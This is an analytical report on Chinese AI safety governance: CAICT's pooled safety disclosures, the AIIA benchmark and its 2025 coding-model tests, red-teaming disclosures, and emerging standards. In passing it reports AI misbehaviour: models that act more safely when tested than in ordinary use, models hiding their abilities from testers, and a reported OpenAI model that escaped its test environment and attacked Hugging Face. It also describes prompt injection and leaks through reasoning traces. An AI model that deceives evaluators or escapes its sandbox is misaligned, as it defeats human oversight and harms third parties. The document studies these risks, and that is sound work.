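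A summary of this kind can show that some Chinese developers have written emergency plans, but not which ones. Customers therefore cannot use it to check whether the developer of a particular chatbot has a plan, and critics cannot use it to accuse a specific signatory of breaking its promise.

There is no public sign of a second round. In its January 2026 report, CAICT still gave the figures from July 2025. Its November 2025 pledge on AI agents contained new promises but no account of how companies had kept the old ones.

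### Why CAICT might pool the answers

Pooling lets CAICT share the lessons of a company's mistakes with other developers without naming the company. If a company publicly admitted that its testers had missed a whole class of attacks, competitors could quote the admission to customers. Leaving out the name also protects users, because a detailed description of one product's safeguards would help people get around them.

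Smaller firms have the most to gain from published safety practices. CAICT writes that companies vary in their ability to run their own tests. Information about vulnerabilities, past cases and defences is also scattered across companies, it says, so most firms that run into a problem cannot draw on what others have learned. A start-up with two safety engineers could copy another company's emergency procedure without knowing who wrote it. Large firms could benefit too. According to CAICT, they usually assign AI safety to one business department, which struggles to coordinate the research, IT and legal staff it needs. An account of how another company gave its safety team the authority to delay a launch would help such firms.

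But a firm can copy a practice only if the summary explains how to do it. Generic summaries protect companies by pooling their practices, but they give others little benefit. A company that has already signed a promise to red-team its models before release learns nothing from a summary that says "Conduct red-team testing before release". It would learn more from an anonymous account of how many people did the testing, how long they took, which attacks worked and who decided that the model was ready.

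Pooling also prevents outsiders from giving individual companies credit or blame. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their promises by looking up what each had disclosed. Nobody could score the eighteen Chinese companies from merged entries. CAICT could reduce this problem without exposing any company by publishing counts, for example that fourteen of eighteen companies red-team every major update (an invented figure). Readers could then see how common a practice was and, a year later, whether more companies had adopted it.

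The companies may also have been cautious because the questions came from an arm of their industry's ministry. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding notes that CAICT's report has four authors, who are affiliated with CAICT, AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. A company could reasonably worry that a frank answer about its failures would reach a regulator even if its name never appeared on the website. That would be a good reason to give a bland answer, though no company has said publicly that it influenced what they wrote.

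### CAICT's practice guide

The January 2026 report also contains a practice guide, which is much more specific about what a company should do. CAICT calls its structure "two horizontals and three verticals" (两横三纵). The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are the development, deployment and use of a model. A company such as Alibaba covers all three stages, while a bank that installs someone else's model only has to deal with deployment and use.

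| Stage | Management measures | Technical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Set safety goals and an acceptable level of risk; assess likely effects when approving a project; reassess after major changes | Screen and clean training data; train the model to prefer safe answers; red-team it and test for false or deceptive answers |
| Deployment | Test settings, connected data and safeguards before launch; scan for vulnerabilities during launch; keep updating afterwards | Secure the cloud systems; audit code and open-source components; filter requests and answers |
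| Use | Build risk controls into business processes; complete the assessments and filings the law requires; label AI content | Limit access; verify users and agents; watermark output; monitor for failures |

All three stages depend on general management. CAICT advises companies to write rules that senior managers approve, form a team with experts in algorithms, data and ethics, and audit the system regularly. China Mobile, for example, has issued internal guidance on the risks of building AI infrastructure, offering AI services and using them. CAICT says Tencent and Alibaba have set up safety governance bodies, but does not describe their powers or size.

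During development, a company first removes harmful or unreliable material from its training data. It then fine-tunes the model on examples of safe behaviour and trains it on pairs of safe and unsafe answers so that it learns the difference. Next, a scoring system rates several answers to the same question and rewards the better ones. After training, the company tests the model. CAICT divides hallucinations, or made-up output, into those that contradict established facts and those that contradict what the user has just told the model. Testers check for the first kind against reliable sources and for the second against the conversation.

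CAICT recommends three layers of safeguards at deployment. A keyword filter stops obviously harmful requests, a second system looks for harmful intent that the words do not reveal, and a third limits what an agent may do. Postal Savings Bank of China combines a keyword filter with a small fine-tuned model to check questions and answers. iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and tries to break into its management pages and model interfaces. A Tencent laboratory has built AI Infra Guard, which scans 30 kinds of AI components for known weaknesses.

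Once people are using a system, the company has to watch how it behaves. CAICT suggests tracking how long users spend with a chatbot and how emotionally involved they become, and changing the model's behaviour if they seem too dependent on it. China Unicom checks its AI applications for data leaks, abuse of permissions and algorithmic faults at every stage until it retires them. For the problems it finds, it decides which need a general solution and which need an individual one.

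These examples are more informative than the pooled summaries because they name the companies, but they are still hard to evaluate. CAICT says the Postal Savings Bank's filters greatly reduced improper output but gives no figure. It also says that a detector for AI face-swapping from Ant Group's technology business was more than 98 percent accurate on several test datasets. How useful that accuracy is depends on how often fakes occur. If one video in a thousand is fake and the detector is right 98 percent of the time about both real and fake videos, it would raise about twenty false alarms for every fake it caught. A bank would need to know the false-alarm rate before buying the detector.

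CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, the Postal Savings Bank, China Mobile and China Unicom for supporting the report, so the companies may well have supplied their own examples. CAICT does not say that it checked the examples.

The examples are also unevenly distributed, with Chinese companies appearing mostly in the parts on cybersecurity, content filters and data protection. For models that deceive their testers, CAICT relies on foreign work, such as Apollo Research's proposal to disguise a test as a routine task and see whether a model reveals a hidden ability. Its example of rules for frontier risk is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it describes as a four-level scale that allows the company to deploy only models of medium risk or below. (OpenAI had dropped that scale in the 2025 version that CAICT cites.) CAICT explains the method of red-teaming, the subject of the pledge's clearest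 promise, but gives no example from a named Chinese company. It mentions Telus, a Canadian telecom operator that built a platform to let all its staff take part in such tests.

### A red-teaming disclosure that others could check

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 model releases by nine Chinese developers and found safety disclosures for only 31, of which nine were available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It counted a disclosure only if the company had published a specific result for a named model, rather than a general assurance. Arab48 (2026), in *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين*, adds that the result could be a number or a substantive conclusion, and that a result for a flagship model did not count for its other sizes and versions. The researchers also warned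 that a company may test a model without publishing anything, so the count measures what outsiders can see.

DeepSeek, for example, states in a general document about its models that it carries out safety evaluations and red-teaming and has internal systems for managing risk, Arab48 reports. These claims may be true, but a reader cannot learn from them which model DeepSeek tested or what it found.

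The following disclosure, invented for illustration, has the same weakness:

> Our professional security team red-teams our models before release and continuously improves their safety.

Here is a version that others could check. The company, model, dates and all the numbers are also invented:

> From 2 to 13 March 2026, six employees red-teamed Model X, version 2.1, with its normal safeguards switched on. They made 2,000 attempts to obtain prohibited help or information, each a conversation of up to ten messages. The model failed in 120 attempts (6 percent): 90 of 1,000 on cyberattacks, 5 of 500 on weapons and 25 of 500 on personal data. We retrained the model and added a filter for requests about cyberattacks. From 23 to 27 March we tested the new version, 2.2. It failed in 20 of the original 2,000 attempts (1 percent) and in 15 of 500 new ones (3 percent). We released version 2.2 on 2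 April.

The number of attempts matters as much as the number of failures. A company that reports no failures after 100 attempts may have a safe model, but a model that fails 3 percent of the time would still pass such a test about one time in twenty. The breakdown is useful because the average of 6 percent hides a rate of 9 percent for cyberattacks and 1 percent for weapons. The company should also say what it counted as a failure, because a vague paragraph about hacking is less serious than working code.

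The retest includes new attempts because a developer can teach a model to refuse the exact requests that worked before. In the example, the model fails on 1 percent of the old requests and 3 percent of the new ones, so retesting only the old ones would make the repair look better than it was. If the 500 attempts were a random sample of similar attacks, the true rate would probably lie between about 2 and 5 percent, but human testers do not choose attacks at random, so the real uncertainty is larger. A low rate also gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 3 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

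An outsider could not confirm that six employees had made 2,000 attempts. But if Model X were open-weight, anyone could download version 2.2, make new attempts of the same kinds and compare the results. A failure rate of 30 percent in the new attempts would need explaining. With a closed model, the version number and date would at least show whether the company had changed the product since the test. The company could keep the most dangerous prompts out of the public text and give them to CAICT in confidence.

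Publishing red-team results can make a company's model look worse than a rival's simply because a skilful red team will find more failures than a careless one. The results can be used to check whether a company found and repaired its own faults, but not to rank companies unless all the models faced the same attacks.

### How to recognise a weak disclosure

The easiest sign to spot is a missing model name. "Our models" could mean a flagship product the company tested for months or a small one it tested for a day. Developers also release the same model in several sizes, and a safeguard that works in one may fail in another.

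A disclosure is of little use without results. Companies often list their methods, such as automated attacks, outside experts or thousands of test questions, but leave out what they found. "Significantly improved" counts as a result only if the company gives the rates before and after. A result can also be descriptive. For example, a company could report that its testers got the model to reveal another user's data, and that it delayed the launch by two weeks to fix the problem.

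Without a date, a reader cannot tell whether the company tested before the release, as the pledge requires, or afterwards. It may also have tested a version that users can no longer buy.

The last sign, which appears only when a company reports more than once, is an account of testing that has not changed even though the company has released several new models. The company has probably copied the old text. An identical description of a safety team proves little, because a team may keep the same structure for years. Regular reports under a company's own name make repeated text easy to notice. CAICT mentions that Microsoft has published a transparency report on responsible AI two years in a row.

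A disclosure can pass all these checks and still be false. CAICT indirectly acknowledges this by recommending tests, trials in controlled environments and cooperation with third parties to ensure that what companies disclose is true and works in practice.

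## Testing models through the alliance

Testing a model is one way to check its developer's claims. Since early 2024, CAICT has worked with members of AIIA to test models through the AI Safety Benchmark, and has found serious weaknesses in Chinese models. In 2025, for example, it rated 11 of 15 coding models as medium or high risk. But it has rarely told the public which models had which weaknesses.

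### How the benchmark works

CAICT started the benchmark with more than 30 other organisations. According to CAICT, the benchmark now has over a million test items, covers more than 30 types of risk and uses over 20 attack methods. The original design sorted the risks into three groups: data security, social ethics and red lines that a model must not cross. Version 2.0, from 2025, has five groups: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier.

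CAICT does not say which organisations wrote the questions, or whether a company could see the ones its own models would face. This matters because developers do write tests with CAICT. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presented a separate benchmark that checks whether models give accurate short answers on safety topics. Nine of the paper's twelve authors worked for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and two worked for CAICT. Developers know a lot about how people use and abuse their products, so their help probably improves the questions, but it also gives them a chance to train their models on the answers.

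Ding reports in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that CAICT invited companies to register for the 2026 round, scheduled the tests for June and July, and said it would then issue certificates and publicise the results. Registration is probably simple, since CAICT asked applicants for another assessment that year, of AI platforms for marketing and customer service, to scan a QR code and fill in an online form by 30 June.

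In these tests, the testers send a model a prepared set of requests. Some are plain, and others use an attack method such as prompt injection, which inserts instructions into material that the model reads. The testers decide which answers break the rules and calculate how often that happens. CAICT has published rates like these, such as the share of malicious requests that models refused, and it also gave each of the coding models a risk level.

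Nobody can judge hundreds of thousands of answers by hand. MLCommons, an industry consortium with a comparable benchmark called AILuminate, uses specialised AI models to decide which answers violate its guidelines, according to its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. CAICT does not explain in its report how it judges answers. The judge's mistakes matter most when the model being tested is fairly safe. If a model gives harmful answers to 2 percent of requests and the judge is wrong about 5 percent of both harmful and harmless answers, the measured rate of harmful answers would be almost 7 percent.

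The meaning of a good result also depends on the grading scale. MLCommons grades models from "Poor" to "Excellent" and warns that a good grade means a model's risk is similar to or lower than that of a reference group of available models, not that the model is free of risk. If every model in the reference group were easy to attack, a model could earn a good grade and still be easy to attack.

### From the first round to the five categories of 2026

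Ding has followed the rounds since they began. The table combines his accounts with Concordia AI's description of the coding test.

| Round | What CAICT tested | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | A broad range of risks in language models | First results, in April 2024 |
| Late 2024 | Nine multimodal models and seven language models, under attack | Scores that it did not attribute to companies |
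| Early 2025 | Hallucination | Results on this subject only, in May 2025 |
| Mid-2025 | Fifteen coding models | Risk levels in July and full results in November |
| 2026 | Five categories of product and system | No results so far |

The first round included some unusual questions about a model's attitude to humans. Ding translates one category as "Appeal for power". *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, refers to "appeals for rights". A chatbot that asks for legal rights raises a different concern from one that seeks power. The Chinese words for rights (权利) and power (权力) sound the same and differ by one character, which may explain the discrepancy. Either way, CAICT was measuring what a model said about itself. A model could deny wanting power and still evade human control when acting as an agent. It could also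 talk about its rights only because a user had asked it to play a robot in a story.

In mid-2025, ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found that CAICT updated its benchmark much more regularly than the organisers of two other Chinese safety benchmarks. The group behind SuperCLUE-Safety had last added a batch of models in January 2024, and the public leaderboard for Flames, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, still showed the results from its launch in late 2023. Ding attributes CAICT's persistence partly to its cooperation with AIIA, which brings in companies. A university group, by contrast, has to find its own participants and money for each round. Ding also thought at the time that CAICT's benchmark was shrinking, since the latest update covered only hallucination, but he later corrected this because he had missed the coding tests.

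Changing the subject of the tests each round helps CAICT keep up with new products, but it makes progress hard to measure. A hallucination rate from one quarter cannot be compared with a rate of successful attacks from the quarter before. CAICT would need to repeat at least some tests on each company's newer models to show whether they had become safer.

The 2026 round has five categories, each of which contains several tests. Ding gives these examples:

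- Under the internal safety of AI, CAICT tests the safety of coding models.
- Under platforms, it tests whether the systems that companies use to develop large models are trustworthy.
- Under applications, it tests AI smartphones.
- Under the use of AI for security, it tests how well agents automate security work.
- Under infrastructure, it assesses the "autonomy rate" of AI coding.

The last two seem to measure usefulness or capability more than harm. An agent could do well in the fourth category by helping a company defend its network, and an autonomy rate presumably measures how much programming an AI system can do without human help. High autonomy could worry a safety researcher but appeal to a customer. Since all of these tests count as *anquan*, a company could earn a certificate without showing that its model refuses dangerous requests.

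CAICT planned to finish the tests in July 2026, but no results or list of entrants appear to be public. The delay may not mean much, since CAICT released the full results of the 2025 coding test four months after the ratings.

### The 2025 test of coding models

The coding test is the most informative test CAICT has published. It covered 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. All three companies had signed the AI Safety Commitments.

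To build its coding test set, CAICT created risky tasks from pieces of code in real open-source projects, then used attack methods to turn the tasks into malicious instructions. The set has more than 15,000 items, covering 9 programming languages, 14 kinds of programming task and 13 attack methods. That is enough to measure an overall rate precisely, but rates for each combination of language, task and method would be much less precise. There are 1,638 possible combinations, so each would have about nine items if CAICT spread the items evenly.

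The tests looked at two kinds of risk, as reported in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. One was malfunction, such as faulty code or invented facts. The other was misuse, such as writing malware. CAICT tested the models on three types of work:

| Type of work | What the model does | What CAICT found |
|---|---|---|
| Text to code | Writes a program from a description | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts; models refused fewer than 40 percent of advanced attacks |
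| Code to code | Rewrites an existing program | Models resisted 53.7 percent of malicious rewriting tasks |
| Code to text | Explains a program in words | Models made errors, but CAICT saw less potential for misuse |

CAICT also found that 9.5 percent of outputs in the text-to-code tests could cause real harm without any changes. It is unclear whether this is a share of all outputs or only of the working attack code. If it is only of the working attack code, the share of all outputs is about 3 percent. Either rate would be worrying for a tool that anyone can download, since a user can try again after a failure. But a program that works in a test may fail against a company with good defences, so these rates do not predict how many attacks would succeed.

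CAICT then sorted the models into four risk levels, rating one model as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Neither Ding nor Concordia AI gives the thresholds between the levels, so a medium rating could mean that a model failed occasionally on serious tasks or often on minor ones. A model rated medium might also have been one point away from high. CAICT describes a general method for prioritizing AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology, but there is no sign that it used this method to rate the models.

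Eleven of the 15 models, or 73 percent, were rated medium or high, so the weaknesses were not confined to one developer. Someone choosing among these models has good reason to add their own safeguards.

The published results don't show readers which model to choose. Ding notes that CAICT anonymised most of its results, and he does not name the two high-risk models. The number of models from each company shows only that at least five of the eleven came from Alibaba, because DeepSeek and Zhipu had six models between them. DeepSeek's two models could have received any ratings, from both good to both high-risk, and Zhipu's four could all have been in the better groups or all in the worse ones. Alibaba looks worse in this calculation only because it had so many models in the test.

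Average rates also hide differences between models. Suppose each of the 15 models faced the same number of text-to-code attempts. The rate of 32.7 percent could mean that each model produced attack code about a third of the time, or that five models did so almost every time and the other ten never did. The problem would be industry-wide in the first case, but a customer could avoid it in the second by choosing a different model.

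Published results that name the models show that such differences can be large enough to matter to a customer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit, published scores from a safety benchmark run at Stanford, on which 1 is the best possible score. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 0.79, Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air 0.55 and DeepSeek's R1 0.48. Their scores for system and operational risks were 0.61, 0.29 and 0.28. These tests were not about coding, so we can't use them to work out which models CAICT considered high risk.

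The best reason for CAICT to withhold the names is that attackers could use them to find the free coding model most likely to write malware, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies already downloaded. However, attackers can test the models themselves, while a small business that wants to use one safely may not have the skill or time. CAICT could have published each model's rating and kept the details of successful attacks private.

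### DeepSeek R1 and other reasoning models

CAICT did name the model in a test it ran with Ant Group, the company behind the Alipay payment service. The model was the largest version of DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before answering. According to ChinAI, CAICT and Ant Group found that 6 percent of these reasoning processes involved sensitive categories and called this a new kind of content security risk.

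A company might filter only a model's final answer. But the model could consider how to carry out a harmful request before refusing it, and leave useful information in its reasoning. If the product displays that reasoning, users can read the information despite the refusal.

The 6 percent figure is hard to interpret without the questions. It would be surprisingly low if the testers had asked only about dangerous or politically sensitive subjects, but high if they had asked for recipes and help with homework. A mention of a sensitive subject may also be harmless, as when a model notes that a request is illegal before declining it. Ant Group develops its own models, so it had a commercial interest in how a competitor performed. That is no reason to dismiss the finding, but it would be easier to trust with the questions and scoring rules.

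CAICT has also reported that the harmful output of a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200 percent under attacks meant to elicit it. The rate therefore tripled, but that could be from 1 to 3 percent or from 20 to 60 percent, and readers can't look up the starting rate because CAICT did not identify the model. CAICT also says, again without naming models, that all current large models have a serious hallucination problem, with made-up output in more than 10 percent of answers from language models and more than 30 percent from multimodal ones.

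Ding also mentions that researchers at Peking University found certain short, harmless-looking inputs that could make R1 reason without ever stopping. A test that only counts harmful answers would have missed this problem, because R1's output was not dangerous. But an attacker could use such inputs to waste a company's computing power and slow down the service for everyone else.

### The state-led benchmark of July 2026

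CAICT admits that the industry has no agreed safety benchmark, and its January 2026 report gives several reasons. Companies and institutes have no common platform for building tests, and leading firms have not brought enough smaller ones into a joint effort. Testers use different methods, datasets and measures, so scores from different institutions cannot be compared. Specialised tests for fields such as finance and medicine are scarce because they require several industries to work together. Some risks, including hallucination and bias, are difficult to measure, and a result from one setting may not be repeatable in another.

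These complaints are odd coming from CAICT, which organises a benchmark with more than 30 partners and a million test items. It apparently does not think the benchmark has become the common standard. It also has an interest in saying so, because the obvious remedy is for more companies to join a large shared programme like the one it runs.

On Monday 13 July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another institute under MIIT, published a notice inviting companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for generative AI. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that applications were due on Tuesday. If this meant the next day, the invitation was mainly useful to organisations that already knew about the plan.

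The centre wants to test for 31 risks in five categories. It lists six main dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It plans to combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, in which software sends a system many unusual inputs to see what breaks. It wants to reduce hallucinations and data leaks and to prevent jailbreaks.

The new benchmark overlaps with AIIA's in subject and method, and both organisers recruit companies to help write the tests. But the centre implicitly criticised CAICT's work by saying that existing frameworks did not meet the complex needs of safety governance. Chen does not report any plan for the institutes to merge the two benchmarks or recognise each other's results. A company may therefore take similar tests at two institutes that answer to the same ministry. The scores would be comparable only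 if the institutes agreed on common questions and definitions, which CAICT says the industry lacks.

The two benchmarks could also take on different roles. The centre wants a standardised platform to support industrial compliance, and China has had a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), since November 2025. Companies might use the new benchmark to check that they meet their obligations, while AIIA continues to use its own to test new products such as coding models and AI phones. But Chen mentions no requirement to use the new benchmark, and none of its six dimensions is specifically about frontier risk.

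### Who enters and who gets named

Companies register for AIIA's benchmark voluntarily, and those confident in their models have more reason to do so. If ten developers' models gave harmful answers to 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 percent of test requests, the average would be 11 percent. If only the best five entered, the published average would be 6 percent, and the industry would look almost twice as safe as it is. If the sixth-best developer joined the next year, the average would rise to 7 percent even if no model had changed, and readers might wrongly conclude that models had become more dangerous.

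Companies can also choose which models to enter and which results to disclose. A developer might enter its flagship model with all the filters switched on, then advertise the certificate next to a cheaper model that CAICT never tested. It might also enter privately, learn that its model did badly and say nothing. CAICT promised to publicise the 2026 results, but it is unclear whether it will name companies that fail.

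The 2025 coding test may have avoided part of this problem by using open-source models, which CAICT could download without permission from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu. But testing only open-source models leaves out developers that keep their models closed, who already reveal the least.

Compulsory tests would bring in the reluctant companies. The law already requires security assessments for some public services, but AIIA's benchmark is voluntary. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the Shanghai AI Laboratory may have the best technical skills in China for evaluating advanced models, but even it seems to have no legal right to demand a competitor's model before release. The laboratory also develops its own models, so rivals would have a reason to object if it had that right.

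Mandatory testing can also mislead people. Graylin and colleagues found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority. Such a company would probably work on the required test only until its model passed. If every model on the market had the same certificate, customers would learn only that each had met the minimum, and they might mistake the certificate for a government guarantee.

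Anonymity encourages companies to enter, and organisers outside China have used it too. When Britain's AI Safety Institute published its first results in May 2024, it gave the five models colours as code names, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). The results could still show that a type of safeguard was generally weak but, like CAICT's pooled disclosures, they put no single developer under pressure to improve.

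Publishing results by name puts pressure on developers but can exaggerate small differences. If one model fails 20 of 500 questions and another fails 25, a ranking would put the first ahead, although the gap could easily be due to chance. A company might then work harder to gain one place in the ranking than to fix a rare but serious fault. Publishing broad grades, along with the number of questions, would make this less likely. CAICT could also give developers a few weeks to fix a fault before naming them.

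### Which questions to ask

Fixed questions make it possible to compare models over time. If a new version fails half as often as the old one on the same test, it may have become safer, or it may only have learned to handle those particular questions, as can happen when a red-team retest only repeats old requests. Test questions can also spread online and end up in the model's training data, so an improvement is weaker evidence of safety the longer the test has stayed the same.

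One answer is to keep changing the questions. *LiveSecBench* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a continuously updated safety benchmark for Chinese-language applications. Software generates the questions and people check them. Another answer is to keep the questions away from developers. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had written itself and that neither model should have seen. This test measured ability, but the same precaution would work for safety tests.

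Secret questions require more trust in the organiser, because outsiders cannot check whether the questions are sensible or the scoring is fair, and a developer that disputes a bad result cannot repeat the test. Any of the AIIA benchmark's 30 or more partners that helped write the questions might also know them. CAICT could keep a fixed set of questions for comparison, add a fresh set that no developer has seen, and publish the scores on both.

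Even fresh questions may not reveal how a model normally behaves. CAICT cites research in which models with strong reasoning and memory behaved more safely during tests than in ordinary use. So the questions would also have to look like ordinary work, as in the disguised tests Apollo Research proposed.

The choice of which risks to test can mislead people more than any of these details. According to Concordia AI, CAICT itself has observed that Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions. A model can do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other. In the scores that the Future of Life Institute published, all three Chinese models did better on content safety than on system and operational risks. DeepSeek's R1, for example, scored 0.54 on the first and 0.28 on the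 second, so a certificate for content safety alone would have left out its weaker result.

AIIA's benchmark has moved some way towards covering frontier risks. Version 2.0 includes a group of frontier tests, and the coding test examined a kind of misuse that could cause severe harm. But Concordia AI found no discussion of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in the CAICT report with the coding results. In the same report, CAICT gave loss of human control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger very severe but unlikely to occur soon. Other groups in China have gone further. Graylin and colleagues describe ForesightSafety Bench, from the scientist Zeng Yi's group in Beijing, which covers catastrophic risks and agents that act on their own. Concordia AI also has its own platform for monitoring frontier risks.

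Frontier tests can overstate a danger, and reassuring results can go out of date within months. CAICT's coding test showed that models would often write attack code, but not that they could carry out a whole attack. PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions, tested this second ability by having models find and attack targets in realistic networks. None of the seven models tested got past real cyber defences, and the researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat. Graylin and colleagues note that by July 2026 an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

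A poor score may also mean that the testers didn't know how to bring out a model's full ability. Graylin and colleagues argue that evaluators of advanced models need access to versions saved during training, internal data and the systems that run the models, not only to a chat window. CAICT can get some of this by downloading an open-weight model, but for a closed model it has to ask the developer.

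## Turning company practice into standards

CAICT tests only the models that companies enter or that anyone can download. A standard can cover more models, because a regulator or a large customer can ask any supplier to meet it. Standards also tend to last longer than a round of tests. A company whose method is written into a standard can keep working as before, while its competitors have to change.

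### The route to a standard

A standard usually begins as one company's own method, such as a checklist for approving new models. An alliance collects several such methods and drafts a common version, which an association can publish as a group standard. A ministry may then issue an industry standard on the subject, or the Standardization Administration of China may issue a national one. Finally, a regulator judges companies by the standard or a buyer writes it into a contract.

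| Document | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Company method | The company | Binds its own staff |
| Group standard | An association | Voluntary |
| Practice guide | TC260's secretariat | Guidance |
| Industry standard | A ministry, such as MIIT | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| National standard | The Standardization Administration of China | Mandatory or recommended, depending on the type |

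Few documents pass through every step. The American company Anthropic proposed its Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect language models to outside data and tools, in November 2024. OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon supported it, according to CAICT. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that by spring 2026 Chinese drafters were working on an industry standard for MCP's security. Chinese suppliers may therefore have to meet a security standard for MCP, although no Chinese alliance chose the protocol.

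A government requirement can also come before the standards that support it. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other bodies required universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees. CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute announced plans for supporting standards only afterwards, on subjects such as risk assessment and the skills reviewers need, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

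CAICT is at an early stage of developing its own industry standard on AI "system risk management capability", which will set requirements for a company's organisation, processes and risk controls throughout a system's life. It describes the project alongside examples of what companies already do, such as Alibaba's compliance points on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property for each stage of a product's life. CAICT argues for a more detailed standard on the grounds that developers find it hard to turn the abstract requirements of international standards into daily practice.

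The standard would assess the company, not its models, so a developer could have the right committees, written rules and audit records and still release a model that helps people write malware. An assessor would also find it easier to check that a risk committee exists than to find out whether it has ever delayed a product.

### Who writes the drafts

The companies involved are easier to identify in *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft practice guide setting out general rules for using AI securely, which TC260's secretariat released for comment in January 2026. The draft names 22 organisations that wrote it and indicates that there were others. Six are technology companies: Volcano Engine, Kuaishou, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group. Two are state-owned banks, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China. The other 14 are mostly state institutes, including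 the industrial security centre that announced its own AI safety benchmark in July 2026.

All six technology companies are large, and the list includes none of the start-ups known mainly for their models, such as DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax or Moonshot. Kuaishou and Xiaomi took part in writing the rules although neither had signed the AI Safety Commitments by July 2025. The list does not show who wrote which clause or whose objections prevailed.

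A practice guide can soon be proposed as a national standard. In March 2026 the secretariat published a draft guide on the security of internet-connected cameras, as the basis for tests under a new labelling scheme. Within weeks, TC260's members were discussing a proposal to turn it into a national standard, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). AI guides could move just as fast, though it is much harder to agree on what makes an AI system safe than on what makes a camera secure.

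Buyers can also encourage companies to follow guidance before it becomes a standard. CAICT advises government bodies that install large models to follow a separate guideline for public-sector use, with centralised security management. A company that wants government customers would have good reason to follow it too.

### Labels that work on every platform

The labelling of AI-generated content has moved much further towards standardisation. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) called for standards and regulations on labelling AI output, with requirements for explicit and implicit labels. Explicit labels are ones people can notice, such as a caption on a video, while implicit labels are embedded in the file, where software can read them. By January 2026, CAICT was listing both among the steps a company should take to comply with the rules on generative AI.

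Labels on AI-generated content can fail when the content moves from one company's service to another's. If someone makes a video with one app and posts it on a rival's platform, the platform may compress the file and damage the data that identifies the video as AI-generated. Even if the data survives, the platform's software may not recognise the format. CAICT says that companies use visible watermarks, hidden watermarks and text labels that do not work together, and that their attempts to recognise one another's labels are still experimental.

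Foreign companies have the same problem. TikTok, Meta and OpenAI use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, to record where a file came from and how people have edited it. According to CAICT, this record is easily lost when people share or re-edit the file. Some platforms also choose not to read or keep other platforms' data, for commercial, technical or privacy reasons.

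Requiring every AI service to add a label is not enough, because the receiving platform must also preserve the label and show it to users. This costs the platform money and mainly helps people judge content made with another company's product. Platforms cannot easily make up for missing labels by detecting AI content themselves, because current detection tools are too inaccurate and expensive, according to CAICT. It also reports that unlabelled AI content is still common on short-video platforms, where some accounts mass-produce posts and fake product pictures to attract customers.

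An alliance is well placed to help because no company can make labels work across platforms alone. Members could agree on one format and exchange sample files to see whether the labels survive. They could do this without revealing how they train their models, and a failure would be easy to demonstrate.

### TC260's safety governance framework

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework is guidance, and ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman presented the contents of version 3.0 as recommendations when it came out on 14 September 2026. But the CAC guided the drafting, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator uses the annual updates to keep its influence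 without rushing out new binding laws. In January 2025, TC260 also published a plan of the standards needed to put the first framework into practice. The framework can therefore give companies an early idea of what a regulator may later ask for.

OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a South Korean column, counts 26 institutes, universities and companies among the drafters of version 3.0. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of them, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC data centre, but none of the companies.

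TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three categories:

| Category | Source of the risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing systems | Made-up answers; poisoned training data; a model that hides its abilities from testers |
| Application | The use and misuse of AI | An agent that exceeds its permissions; a robot that injures someone; automated cyberattacks |
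| Derivative | Wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | Disruption of social structures; AI that escapes human control |

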